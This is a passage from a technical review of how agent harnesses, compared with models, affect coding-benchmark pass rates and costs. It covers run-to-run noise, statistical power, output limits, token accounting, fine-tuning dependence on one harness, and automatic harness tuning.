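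Smaller connection faults are easy to overlook. OpenCode downloads its search program the first time it needs it, which fails when the benchmark blocks the network. Liu and Han therefore installed the program in advance. Without the program, OpenCode's pass rate on their 45 hardest tasks was 11 points lower with one of the models. In another study, METR found that its scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

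### How much repeats differ

Agents make different choices each time they attempt a task, so pass rates vary even when nothing has changed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites an experiment in which Bjarnason and colleagues measured six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The pass rate of a single measurement varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at the model's least random setting.

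This variation makes differences look larger than they are in comparisons of many harnesses. If seven equally good harnesses were each measured once, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and worst scores would differ by about four points on average.

A standard approximation gives the number of measurements each harness needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d:

n ≈ 16 (σ / d)²,

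where σ is the standard deviation between repeats. With σ = 1.5 points, a difference of two points takes nine measurements per harness and a difference of one point takes 36.

On a single task, results can vary more between attempts by the same agent than between agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka asked agents to improve a program that predicts late flights, and made 52 attempts with each of six combinations of agent and model. On their measure of accuracy, attempts by one combination typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst combinations were 0.0095 apart. When two combinations were compared on three attempts each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 attempts each.

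### Why 45 tasks can miss a dozen points

Liu and Han explain that a single comparison on their 45 hardest tasks reveals little about which harness is better, because a statistical test can use only the tasks that one harness passes and the other fails. Two measurements typically disagree on about 14% of tasks, or six of 45.

If the harnesses are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, so the probability that all m disagreements favor the same harness is 2 × (1/2)^m. Researchers usually call a difference significant when a result at least as lopsided as the one observed would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

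| Tasks only harness A passed | Tasks only harness B passed | Difference on 45 tasks | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 11.1 points | 6.3% |
| 6 | 0 | 13.3 points | 3.1% |
| 7 | 1 | 13.3 points | 7.0% |
| 8 | 1 | 15.6 points | 3.9% |

A significant result requires at least six disagreements, and if there are only six, all must point the same way. The number of disagreements varies by chance and reaches six only about 62% of the time. Liu and Han calculate that a true difference of 12.9 points on 45 tasks would be significant in only half of comparisons. On their larger set of 447 tasks, a true difference of 5.2 points would be significant in four out of five.

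These figures assume the usual rate of disagreement. A harness that severely hurt the model's performance would cause many more disagreements, and 45 tasks would be enough to detect the problem.

### Evidence for large effects

The first version of *Claw-SWE-Bench* compared five harnesses, all with full adapters, on the 350 tasks. Their pass rates differed by up to 12.5 points with GLM 5.1 and 27.4 points with the weaker Qwen 3.6-flash. The September revision covers seven harnesses and three models, with three measurements of each combination. Its largest gap is 24.3 points, again with Qwen 3.6-flash.

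The gaps between harnesses are too large to be noise. Even with the strongest of the three models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Hermes Agent passed 81.7% of the tasks and GenericAgent passed 71.5%. GenericAgent also produced about half as much output, so it may have done less work on each task. One of the seven harnesses, Meta-Harness, had been tuned on the same tasks, so its scores are not comparable with the rest.

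Harness-Bench, by Yao and colleagues, covers more models but does not repeat runs. It pairs seven harnesses with ten models on 274 general work tasks, such as updating records or repairing a program, and gives partial credit for finished parts. In the current version, the best and worst harnesses differ by 5.0 to 9.5 points with nine of the models and by 39.2 points with Qwen3.8-27B. Liu and Han cite a spread of 23.8 points from an earlier version with six harnesses.

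The smaller of these gaps are not much larger than the four points that noise alone might produce, but one harness, Nanobot, came last with six of the ten models. Chance would put any given harness last only once or twice. Without Nanobot, the gap shrinks to about four points or less for five of the nine models. The benchmark therefore offers good evidence that Nanobot is weak and much less evidence of differences among the other six harnesses. Six different harnesses came first with at least one model, so none led consistently.

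Harnesses differ more in how many tasks they fully complete than in their average scores. With GLM-5.3, OpenCode earned full credit on 35.8% of the tasks and Codex on 22.3%, although their average scores were less than two points apart. Users who need finished work may therefore care about a difference between harnesses that average scores don't show.

### Liu and Han's comparison with repeats

Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the measurements. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks each combination passed, with repeats separated by commas.

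| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

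With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent led OpenCode by five tasks, or 11 points, in the first measurement. In the repeat, each of the three harnesses passed 24 tasks. The harnesses' average scores across the seven models differed by at most 1.5 points, and none of these differences was significant.

The larger set of 447 tasks puts tighter limits on the differences between harnesses. Four of the models were run on it, which gives 12 comparisons between two harnesses. In eight of them, the 90% interval lies within ±5 points, which rules out a larger difference with reasonable confidence. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, which have the longest and shortest instructions, differed by 0.2 points on average across the four models.

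Measurements need repeating even with a larger task set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first measurement. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a significant difference when that measurement is taken alone. Across both measurements, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

Liu and Han also counted how many individual tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median was 13% after a repeat and also 13% after a change of harness, compared with 26% after a change of model. This is their most striking result, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model passes a task with probability p in one harness and q in another, the outcomes differ with probability

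p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If a task has a 50% chance of passing in both harnesses, one run in each will give different results 50% of the time. If the chance is 60% in one harness and 40% in the other, the results will differ 52% of the time. A true harness effect of 20 points on such tasks would therefore barely change the number of tasks with different results, so the limits on the pass rates are the better evidence.

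The same noise affects comparisons of which tasks a harness can solve. In *Pairing Matters* (2026), Qwen3-Coder solved 79 different tasks across six harnesses, but only five of them in all six. Such a small overlap can occur without a strong harness effect, because a task that the model solves half the time in every harness has only a 1 in 64 chance of being solved in all six. Liu and Han tested directly for stable advantages with their two Qwen models. In 12 cases, exactly one of two harnesses solved a task in the first measurement, and exactly one solved it in the repeat. It was the same harness both times in five cases and a different one in seven.

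With Claude Opus 5, the unmodified version of Claude Code passed 35 or 36 of the 45 tasks. It passed 36 and 37 without the file-editing tools, 34 without the shell, and 34 in a release a year older. Without the shell, the model could not run tests, yet it passed nearly as many tasks, so feedback from failed runs apparently contributed little. The model may have remembered some of the published fixes, and others may have been clear from reading the code. Either way, this benchmark is a poor measure of how well a harness supports recovery.

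### When the harness cuts off the response

The clearest harness effect in Liu and Han's data appeared with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set, where OpenCode's pass rate was 8 to 9 points lower than those of the other two harnesses. A likely cause is the output limit, the maximum length of a single model response.

OpenCode limited each response to 32,000 tokens. In 38 attempts, the model reached this limit while still reasoning, before it had called a tool. OpenCode did not ask it to continue, and in 34 of these attempts the truncated response was the last step. Of those 34 attempts, 33 failed and 32 left the code unchanged. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 attempts but nearly always prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended at the limit. In mini-SWE-agent, no response came close to the limit.

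Two follow-up experiments gave weaker results than these counts suggest. On 73 affected tasks, raising the limit to 131,000 tokens increased the number of successful attempts from 86 to 99 out of 146, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding Claude Code's continuation prompt to OpenCode raised the pass rate on 41 tasks from 58.5% to 63.4%, which was also not significant. All 41 tasks had failed the first time, but more than half of the new attempts passed even without the added prompt, because the model often didn't write such a long response again.

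The limit probably explains about half of OpenCode's deficit. When Liu and Han excluded tasks where either harness reached a limit or lost an attempt to a technical fault, OpenCode trailed Claude Code by 3.4 points instead of 7.9, and mini-SWE-agent by 4.6 instead of 9.2.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode passed 27 of the 45 hardest tasks both times, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than two points apart with that model, so OpenCode was not generally worse.

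### Four more comparisons

In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code and Codex with two general harnesses of its own, measuring the task length at which each agent succeeded half the time. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop. It tested GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, in which several model calls propose each action and others choose among the proposals.

When METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither commercial product therefore had a detectable advantage with the models tested, both of which are now old. The products may have been at a disadvantage, since their makers designed them mainly for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended its work by offering further help, although no user was present. METR also quadrupled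 the token budget for Claude Code, which barely changed its result.

Arjmandi compared vendors' harnesses with deepagents, a harness that works with models from any provider. He ran two attempts at each of 80 tasks from a private collection, whose solutions the models are unlikely to have seen. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran three open-source harnesses once on 50 command-line tasks. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, used 642 tasks from a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, with one counted attempt per task.

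| Source | Model | Harnesses | Pass rates, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arjmandi | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Agent SDK, deepagents | 48.8%, 50.0% |
| | GPT-5.5 | Codex SDK, deepagents | 55.6%, 54.4% |
| Vats and Golev | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Goose, OpenCode, OpenHands | 48%, 50%, 50% |
| | MiniMax M2.5 | Goose, OpenCode, OpenHands | 38%, 46%, 46% |
| Dan and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | mini-SWE-agent, Pi, OpenCode | 95.6%, 96.6%, 96.4% |
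| | Kimi K3 | mini-SWE-agent, Pi, OpenCode | 97.5%, 96.0%, 97.7% |
| | Inkling | mini-SWE-agent, Pi, OpenCode | 89.9%, 84.1%, 91.6% |

Most of the differences are small, but the smaller studies cannot rule out larger differences. Arjmandi's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.8 runs from 10.0 points in favor of deepagents to 7.5 points in favor of Anthropic's harness.

Arjmandi's average also combines opposite results. Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks from real codebases but 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest problems. These differences almost cancel out when weighted by the number of tasks. He chose this split after seeing the data, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it is real, the overall result depends mostly on the mix of tasks.

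Dan and colleagues had enough tasks to detect fairly small differences, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 passed nearly every task, so a better harness could do little to raise their scores. With Inkling, the weakest of the three models, Pi scored significantly lower than the other harnesses, by 5.8 to 7.5 points.

### Where the disagreements come from

The most dramatic results have different explanations, and only some of them concern the quality of the harness.

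| Reported effect | Probable main explanation |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw gains more than 50 points with a better adapter | Unequal connection to the benchmark |
| Qwen3.8-27B scores 39.2 points lower in Goose than in OpenCode | A small model that uses Goose's tools badly |
| Lewis's modified harness solves 72 tasks instead of 43 | A very small context window |
| OpenCode trails by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B | The output limit, for about half of the gap |
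| HY4-Preview passes five more tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode | Noise, since the lead vanished in the repeat |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passes 10.2 points more in Hermes Agent than in GenericAgent | A real difference between the harnesses |

Limits are hard to classify because users face them too. A harness that handles a small context window well is better for someone whose model has a small window, but that advantage may disappear with a larger one. Time limits are hard to classify for the same reason. Arjmandi stopped attempts after 20 minutes, which ended 32 of 160 attempts in deepagents with Claude Opus 4.8 and only one in Anthropic's harness. In 11 of the 32, the code was already correct. Counting these as failures would have made the measured harness effect much larger.

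The choice of harnesses also affects the results. Liu and Han compared three established coding tools, while Zheng and colleagues included general-purpose agents. A wider selection is more likely to contain a weak harness, so both studies can be right.

### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the harness often influences the result more than the model does. They limit this claim to long tasks and to leading models of similar ability. The argument depends on three premises:

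1. Changing only the harness can change the score a lot.
2. Changing between comparable models changes it less.
3. The two changes are measured on equal terms.

There is good evidence that changing the harness can have a large effect. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a SWE-bench Pro leaderboard on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. They also cite a gap of nearly 48 points between two harnesses for o4-mini on another benchmark. But Liu and Han's results show that effects this large are not typical of established coding harnesses.

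The premise about models is true partly by definition, because anyone who selects models of similar ability will find small differences between them. On the same leaderboard, the six best models were only 4.9 points apart in the standard harness. With a wider selection, the choice of model can affect results more than the choice of harness. Liu and Han cite a benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, in which scores varied by 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness and by 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model.

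The argument is weakest in comparing models and harnesses on equal terms. The thesis requires the models to be similar but not the harnesses, so a single poor harness can make harnesses as a group look more important. The leaderboard figures also come from public rankings, without the controls for connection and noise that an experiment would need.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe an experiment that could refute their thesis. It would test every model with every harness, calculate the variance across harnesses for each model and across models for each harness, and compare the averages. If the variance across models were larger, the thesis would be wrong for those tasks. They also report a controlled experiment that supports the thesis.

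Harness-Bench tests combinations of models and harnesses, although its tasks go beyond coding. For the eight models that Yao and colleagues accessed through a provider, the average variance is 5.0 across harnesses and 5.1 across models. Without the Nanobot harness, it is 3.2 across harnesses and 5.2 across models. A single weak harness therefore accounts for much of the apparent importance of harnesses in this benchmark. Both variances also include noise, because each combination was measured only once.

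Dan and colleagues made a similar calculation for their three models and three harnesses. The model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the harness 0.3%, and particular pairings of the two 0.4%. Differences between tasks explained 32%, and most of the rest was variation between attempts. This contradicts the thesis for these tasks. However, with only three models, the result depends heavily on Inkling, which did clearly worse than the other two.

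The harness doesn't matter more than the model in general, though it can for someone who is choosing between several nearly equal models and considering an unsuitable harness. The paper's recommendation that leaderboards name the harness behind every score is sound even if its thesis is wrong.

### Differences in cost

Cost varies more between harnesses than pass rate does. The table shows the average cost of an attempt at one of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks, at the providers' list prices. Where there are two figures, the second is from the repeat.

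| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash (yuan) | 0.56, 0.52 | 0.97, 1.06 | 1.81, 2.09 | 3.2, 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview (yuan) | 2.41, 1.63 | 4.13, 3.20 | 2.86, 2.42 | 1.7, 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (yuan) | 0.66 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (dollars) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 1.08 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost more than OpenCode but did not perform detectably better. Over two measurements, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

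These differences come from the instructions and tool descriptions that the harness sends with every request, the amount of history it keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code sent an average of 75,286 tokens per step, 2.1 times OpenCode's 35,039. The model also took 1.6 times as many steps in Claude Code, so the total input was 3.4 times as large, which is close to the difference in cost. Claude Code's longer instructions account for about a quarter of the gap per step. Most of the gap comes from the history, which grew to about 168,000 tokens in Claude Code before compaction, compared with 78,000 in OpenCode.

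A harness with short instructions can still use many tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. The longer history added more tokens than the shorter instructions saved, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

The provider's cache can create even larger differences. If a share h of the input comes from the cache and cached text costs a fraction c of the normal price, the average price of input is

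1 − h + hc

times the normal price. With c = 0.1, a harness that gets 95% of its input from the cache pays 14.5% of the normal price, about a seventh of what it would pay without the cache. In one comparison by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the same job cost $0.08 in the harness pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, mostly because the provider served much less of Claude Code's input from its cache. This depends on the connection between harness and provider, so another provider might produce a very different ratio.

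Some published cost differences are partly due to errors in counting tokens. Some harnesses include cached text in their input token counts, and others report it separately. Arjmandi's software treated all harnesses alike, so it counted cached text twice for deepagents. For example, an attempt with 1,000 input tokens, 950 of them read from or written to the cache, was recorded as 1,950. His August paper reported that a solved task cost 2.6 times as much in deepagents as in Anthropic's harness and 1.8 times as much as in OpenAI's. The corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 and about 1.2. The comparison with Anthropic's harness remains uncertain because 58 attempts have no record of token use.

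A similar problem probably affects Vats and Golev's finding that OpenCode used 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, their figures imply that Goose used about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 per turn. That is too few for a harness that sends its instructions and the growing history with every request. Goose's reported total may leave out most of this repeated input, although Vats and Golev consider the ratio reliable because it uses the totals each harness reports. In Harness-Bench, OpenCode used only 1.3 times as many tokens per task as Goose.

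Even the ranking of harnesses by cost can change between studies. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code was the most expensive harness in Liu and Han's experiment but the cheapest of seven in Harness-Bench, where OpenCode cost six times as much. The studies used different tasks and versions, but their token counts are also hard to reconcile. Claude Code averaged 7,700 tokens per request in Harness-Bench, less than half the size of the first request in Liu and Han's experiment. Short auxiliary requests may have lowered the average, or one of the studies may have missed some tokens. A team can avoid this uncertainty by running both harnesses on a few of its own tasks and comparing the provider's bills.

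## Why the effect of a harness depends on the model

In Harness-Bench, the choice of harness mattered far more with Qwen3.8-27B than with the other nine models. Statisticians call this kind of dependence an interaction between harness and model.

*Pairing Matters* tested small open models on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. These are the results for two of the models with two harnesses.

| Model | Tasks passed in OpenHands | Tasks passed in SWE-agent | Advantage of OpenHands |
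|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 63 | 22 | +41 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 42 | 51 | −9 |

The size of the interaction is the difference between the two advantages, 41 − (−9) = 50 points. It would be zero if OpenHands helped both models equally.

Each model made only one attempt per task. If the four scores are independent, the difference between the harness's effects on the two models has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 9.5 points, so chance can't explain it. GLM's nine-point advantage in SWE-agent is much less certain, with a standard error of about 7 points. The choice of harness clearly affects Qwen more than GLM, but the same harness may be best for both.

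In 95% of Qwen's failed attempts in SWE-agent, the agent got stuck or hit a limit before finishing a repair, compared with 32% of its failed attempts in OpenHands. For GLM in SWE-agent, the share was only 35%. Some of this interaction between model and harness may come from the limits themselves, because they differed between harnesses and the researchers adjusted some of them during the experiment. Qwen's developers report pass rates of 70.6 to 71.3% in three harnesses, so the model is not always this sensitive to the harness.

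*How good is your harness?* also finds that some harnesses work better with some models than with others. It uses a statistical method to split scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 into a part due to the model and a part due to the harness.

### Do stronger models need less help?

If a harness mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, it should matter less as models improve. The planning experiment by Fan and colleagues supports this for one feature. With planning switched on, the harness prompts the model to write a plan before it acts and gives it a tool for updating the plan. The harness adds the current plan to every request, so it stays visible however long the history gets. The table shows pass rates, with the average cost per task in parentheses.

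| Model | SWE-bench Verified, no plan | SWE-bench Verified, plan | Terminal-Bench 2.1, no plan | Terminal-Bench 2.1, plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% ($0.02) | 25.2% ($0.09) | 9.0% ($0.08) | 13.5% ($0.14) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% ($0.25) | 44.0% ($0.34) | 28.1% ($0.38) | 28.1% ($0.28) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% ($3.31) | 65.8% ($2.33) | 46.1% ($2.52) | 44.9% ($2.43) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% ($4.65) | 68.6% ($3.14) | 39.3% ($3.71) | 37.1% ($2.22) |

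With a plan, the smallest model gained 11.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, the only statistically significant change in pass rate. The share of attempts it ended there before editing anything fell from 68.6% to 27.8%.

The two strongest models almost never stopped that early, so the plan could rescue few of their runs. It mainly led them to make fewer checks after an edit, which lowered their costs on SWE-bench Verified by about 30%. Their pass rates also fell slightly in all four comparisons. None of these drops is significant, but the agents may have skipped a few useful checks.

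The evidence from whole harnesses is weaker. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, a November 2026 blog post by micjm, analyzes data from the software company Ramp, which ran models in their makers' own harnesses and in a generic one with only a shell. The table shows the three models that lost the most performance in the generic harness and the three that lost the least. The ability index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that rates models.

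| Model | Ability index | Own harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

Among the 13 models analyzed, stronger models tended to lose less. Ability explained 30% of the variation in losses. If ability and losses were unrelated, a trend at least this strong would appear 5.1% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

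This comparison cannot separate the strength of a model from the quality of its own harness. A model could lose a lot because it is weak, because its maker's harness is unusually good, or because its maker trained it heavily on that harness. Fable and Opus both come from Anthropic, and Terra and Luna both come from OpenAI, so the contrast in the table may reflect differences between the companies rather than model strength. The trend does not appear within OpenAI's pair, since Terra has twice Luna's index but lost exactly as much. A better test would run strong and weak models from each company in several companies' harnesses.

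The results also depend on which neutral harness a study chooses. In *Harness or Model?*, GPT-5.5 did about as well with deepagents as with OpenAI's harness.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) contradicts the claim more directly, though it studies tasks outside coding. Starace tested five models in three harnesses on questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst harness was 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the weakest Claude model tested), 14 for Claude Opus 4.7 (the strongest), and 6 for GPT-5.5. When Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault, the gap for Opus grew to 28 points.

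Some of that gap may come from the tools, since the simplest harness, a ReAct loop, had a web browser where the other two had a search tool. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and that reasoning might have made up for a poor harness. Still, two leading models differed greatly in how sensitive they were to the harness, so a model's general ability is a poor guide to how much the harness will matter.

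A model that is sensitive to its harness may do better in a simpler one. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, GLM-5.3-Flash's chain completion rate was 29.3 percentage points lower in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, the smallest harness. The model broke working tests in 26% of chains in mini-SWE-agent and in 36 to 62% in the three larger harnesses.

A harness feature that corrects a weakness in models, such as stopping too early, becomes less useful once models no longer have that weakness. Other features remain useful to strong models. In Fan and colleagues' SWE-bench tests with the smallest context window, shortening the history helped the two strongest models the most, because a long history doesn't fit in the window however capable the model is.

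### How training ties a model to its tools

Developers often train models for agent work on recorded attempts. Each example contains the harness's instructions, its tool descriptions and the history so far, followed by the model's next reply, and training makes that reply more likely. This procedure doesn't separate general skill from the conventions of one harness, so the model learns how to repair code along with the tool names, the call format and habits such as how long to read before editing.

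*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the task was to write a missing method in Django. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 52.92 answering directly and 0 in SWE-agent with a limit of ten steps. A model of the same size fine-tuned for SWE-agent scored 24.51 in that harness but only 5.85 answering directly. These are old, small models, and ten steps is a tight limit, but the fine-tuned model had apparently lost most of its ability to do the task without the harness.

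Differences between harnesses are smaller but still large. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compared four fine-tuned models with the models they were fine-tuned from, using SWE-bench Verified. Each group below lists the original model first.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
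| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| | | | | |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The Nebius model, trained on attempts in OpenHands, lost 29 points when it was moved to mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego, also trained in OpenHands, lost even more in OpenCode because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not read. In most attempts, the harness therefore found no action to carry out.

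Thangarajah and colleagues attribute these losses to fine-tuning, because the original models' scores vary by fewer points. But the original models also start with much lower scores, so they have fewer points to lose. Qwen3-32B fell from 29.0% with OpenHands to 8.0% with mini-SWE-agent, a relative drop of 72%, while the three models fine-tuned from it lost between 29% and 69% of their OpenHands scores. By this measure, fine-tuning made the models less dependent on OpenHands, at least in this comparison.

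Each model's gain from training, measured in each harness, is more informative. The Nebius model gained 24.5 points in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. Training in one harness therefore helped in all four, but by very different amounts. SWE-Lego in OpenCode is the only case in the table where a fine-tuned model did worse than its original. The OpenHands figures are less comparable than the rest because most of them are the developers' own published results.

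Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that much of what fails to transfer is planning, including unwritten habits such as when to stop exploring. To test how much plans matter, they ran Qwen3-Coder-30B in Claude Code. It passed 42.8% of the tasks without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with a plan written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They credit the whole gain to the quality of the plan. However, Sonnet could explore the code for up to 500 steps before writing its plan, so the plan may have contained the diagnosis. In that case, the 15-point gain over no plan came more from a stronger model's help than from planning itself.

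The researchers also trained the same Qwen model on 576 successful attempts in Claude Code, each beginning with a written plan, and tested it in other harnesses.

| Harness | Without a plan, before and after training | With its own plan, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, same version as in training | 42.8%, 52.8% | 48.2%, 55.8% |
| OpenCode | 46.0%, 47.6% | 47.4%, 49.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4%, 39.2% | 37.2%, 42.4% |

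In one paper, a model working without a plan gained 10.0 points in the harness it was trained in, but only 1.6 and 3.8 in two others. The paper concludes that the model learned a general skill because it improved in every harness, but most of the benefit did not carry over. Training on a mixture of formats does not fully solve this problem either. Nex-N1 was trained that way, and it kept its score in Claude Code but lost about half of it in OpenCode.

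### When an update changes the harness

A coding agent's harness often changes without the user choosing it, because the software updates itself. If the agent then gets worse, users tend to blame the model. To test how much the harness contributes to such changes, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks (*Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, 2026).

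The pass rate did not improve significantly over the 35 releases, and some early versions did better than later ones. With only 50 tasks, a small upward trend could have gone undetected, and a difference between two particular releases would have to be large to be distinguishable from chance. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls, and the rise in token use is less likely to be due to chance than the differences in pass rate.

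Releases with many new features tended to have higher pass rates (a correlation of 0.44) and higher costs. Releases that were mostly bug fixes used more tokens without passing more tasks. The riskiest changes were to the code that communicates with the model and the code that manages the history, both of which affect what the model receives. Changes to security and the extension system were mostly harmless. These are correlations, and a release usually changes many things at once.

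Every harmful change that Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe had passed the project's automatic tests. Such tests can check that a tool returns the right text, but not whether the model now needs twice as many steps. A full benchmark could measure that, but running one for every release would be expensive, since the five projects in the study publish between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. A team that relies on an agent can keep a fixed version of the harness and try each new one on a few of its own tasks before switching.

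### Automatic harness improvement

Developers usually improve a harness by reading failed attempts and changing whatever seems to have caused them. In Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, agents do this work themselves. The system starts from a harness with a single shell tool and repeats the following procedure:

1. The coding agent attempts all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 twice.
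2. A second agent reads the records, writes a report on why each task succeeded or failed, and summarizes the reports.
3. A third agent edits the harness. It can change the instructions, the tools and their descriptions, the code that runs around each step (the middleware), and a file of lessons for later attempts, among other parts.
4. For every edit, the third agent records which tasks it expects to fix and which it might break.
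5. After the next round of attempts, the system compares these predictions with the results and reverses edits that did not work.

All three agents used GPT-5.4. The third agent cannot change the model, its reasoning budget or the tests, so it can't raise the score that way.

The pass rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0% over ten rounds, which took about 32 hours. OpenAI's Codex harness scored 71.9%. Luck probably accounts for part of the gain, because Lin and colleagues ran the search once and selected the best version by its score on the same tasks. With two attempts per task, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions could easily be a few points above their average.

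To find out which parts helped, the researchers added them to the starting harness one at a time.

| Part added | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|
| File of lessons | +5.6 |
| Tools | +3.3 |
| Middleware | +2.2 |
| Instructions | −2.3 |
| All four | +7.3 |

The two smallest changes are about two tasks each and may be noise. The three positive effects add up to 11.1 points, more than the parts gained when combined. Lin and colleagues explain that several of the parts push the agent to recheck its work, so combining them wastes steps on long tasks. On the 30 hardest tasks, the agent scored 63.3% with the file of lessons alone and 53.3% with the full harness.

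The third agent was much better at predicting which tasks would improve than which would get worse. It identified about half of the tasks that improved, but only 11% of those that got worse. Random guessing would have identified 10.6% and 5.4%, respectively.

The improved harness transferred better to other models than to other tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2, it raised the pass rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 10.1 points, Qwen 3.6 Plus by 6.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 5.1. GPT-5.4 itself gained only 2.3 points with its reasoning effort set higher or lower than during the search, perhaps because the harness's time and step limits no longer fit. But these gains were all on tasks used in the search, so they include the benefit of any lessons specific to those tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which the search had not used, the pass rate rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks out of 500, though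 the harness used 12% fewer tokens.

Lin and colleagues cite Meta-Harness, published in March 2026, as one of the few earlier systems that improve the whole harness and not just the prompt. Zheng and colleagues' comparison included a harness of the same name that was tuned on the benchmark's own tasks, so it is hard to tell how well its gains would transfer to other tasks.

### Evaluating what a model can do

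A benchmark score shows what a model achieved in one harness, so it is at best a lower limit on what the model can do. Starace cites an estimate by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified when evaluators put little effort into improving its performance and 62.2% when they put in more. METR describes its measurements of task length as reasonable lower limits. It spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and less on the others.

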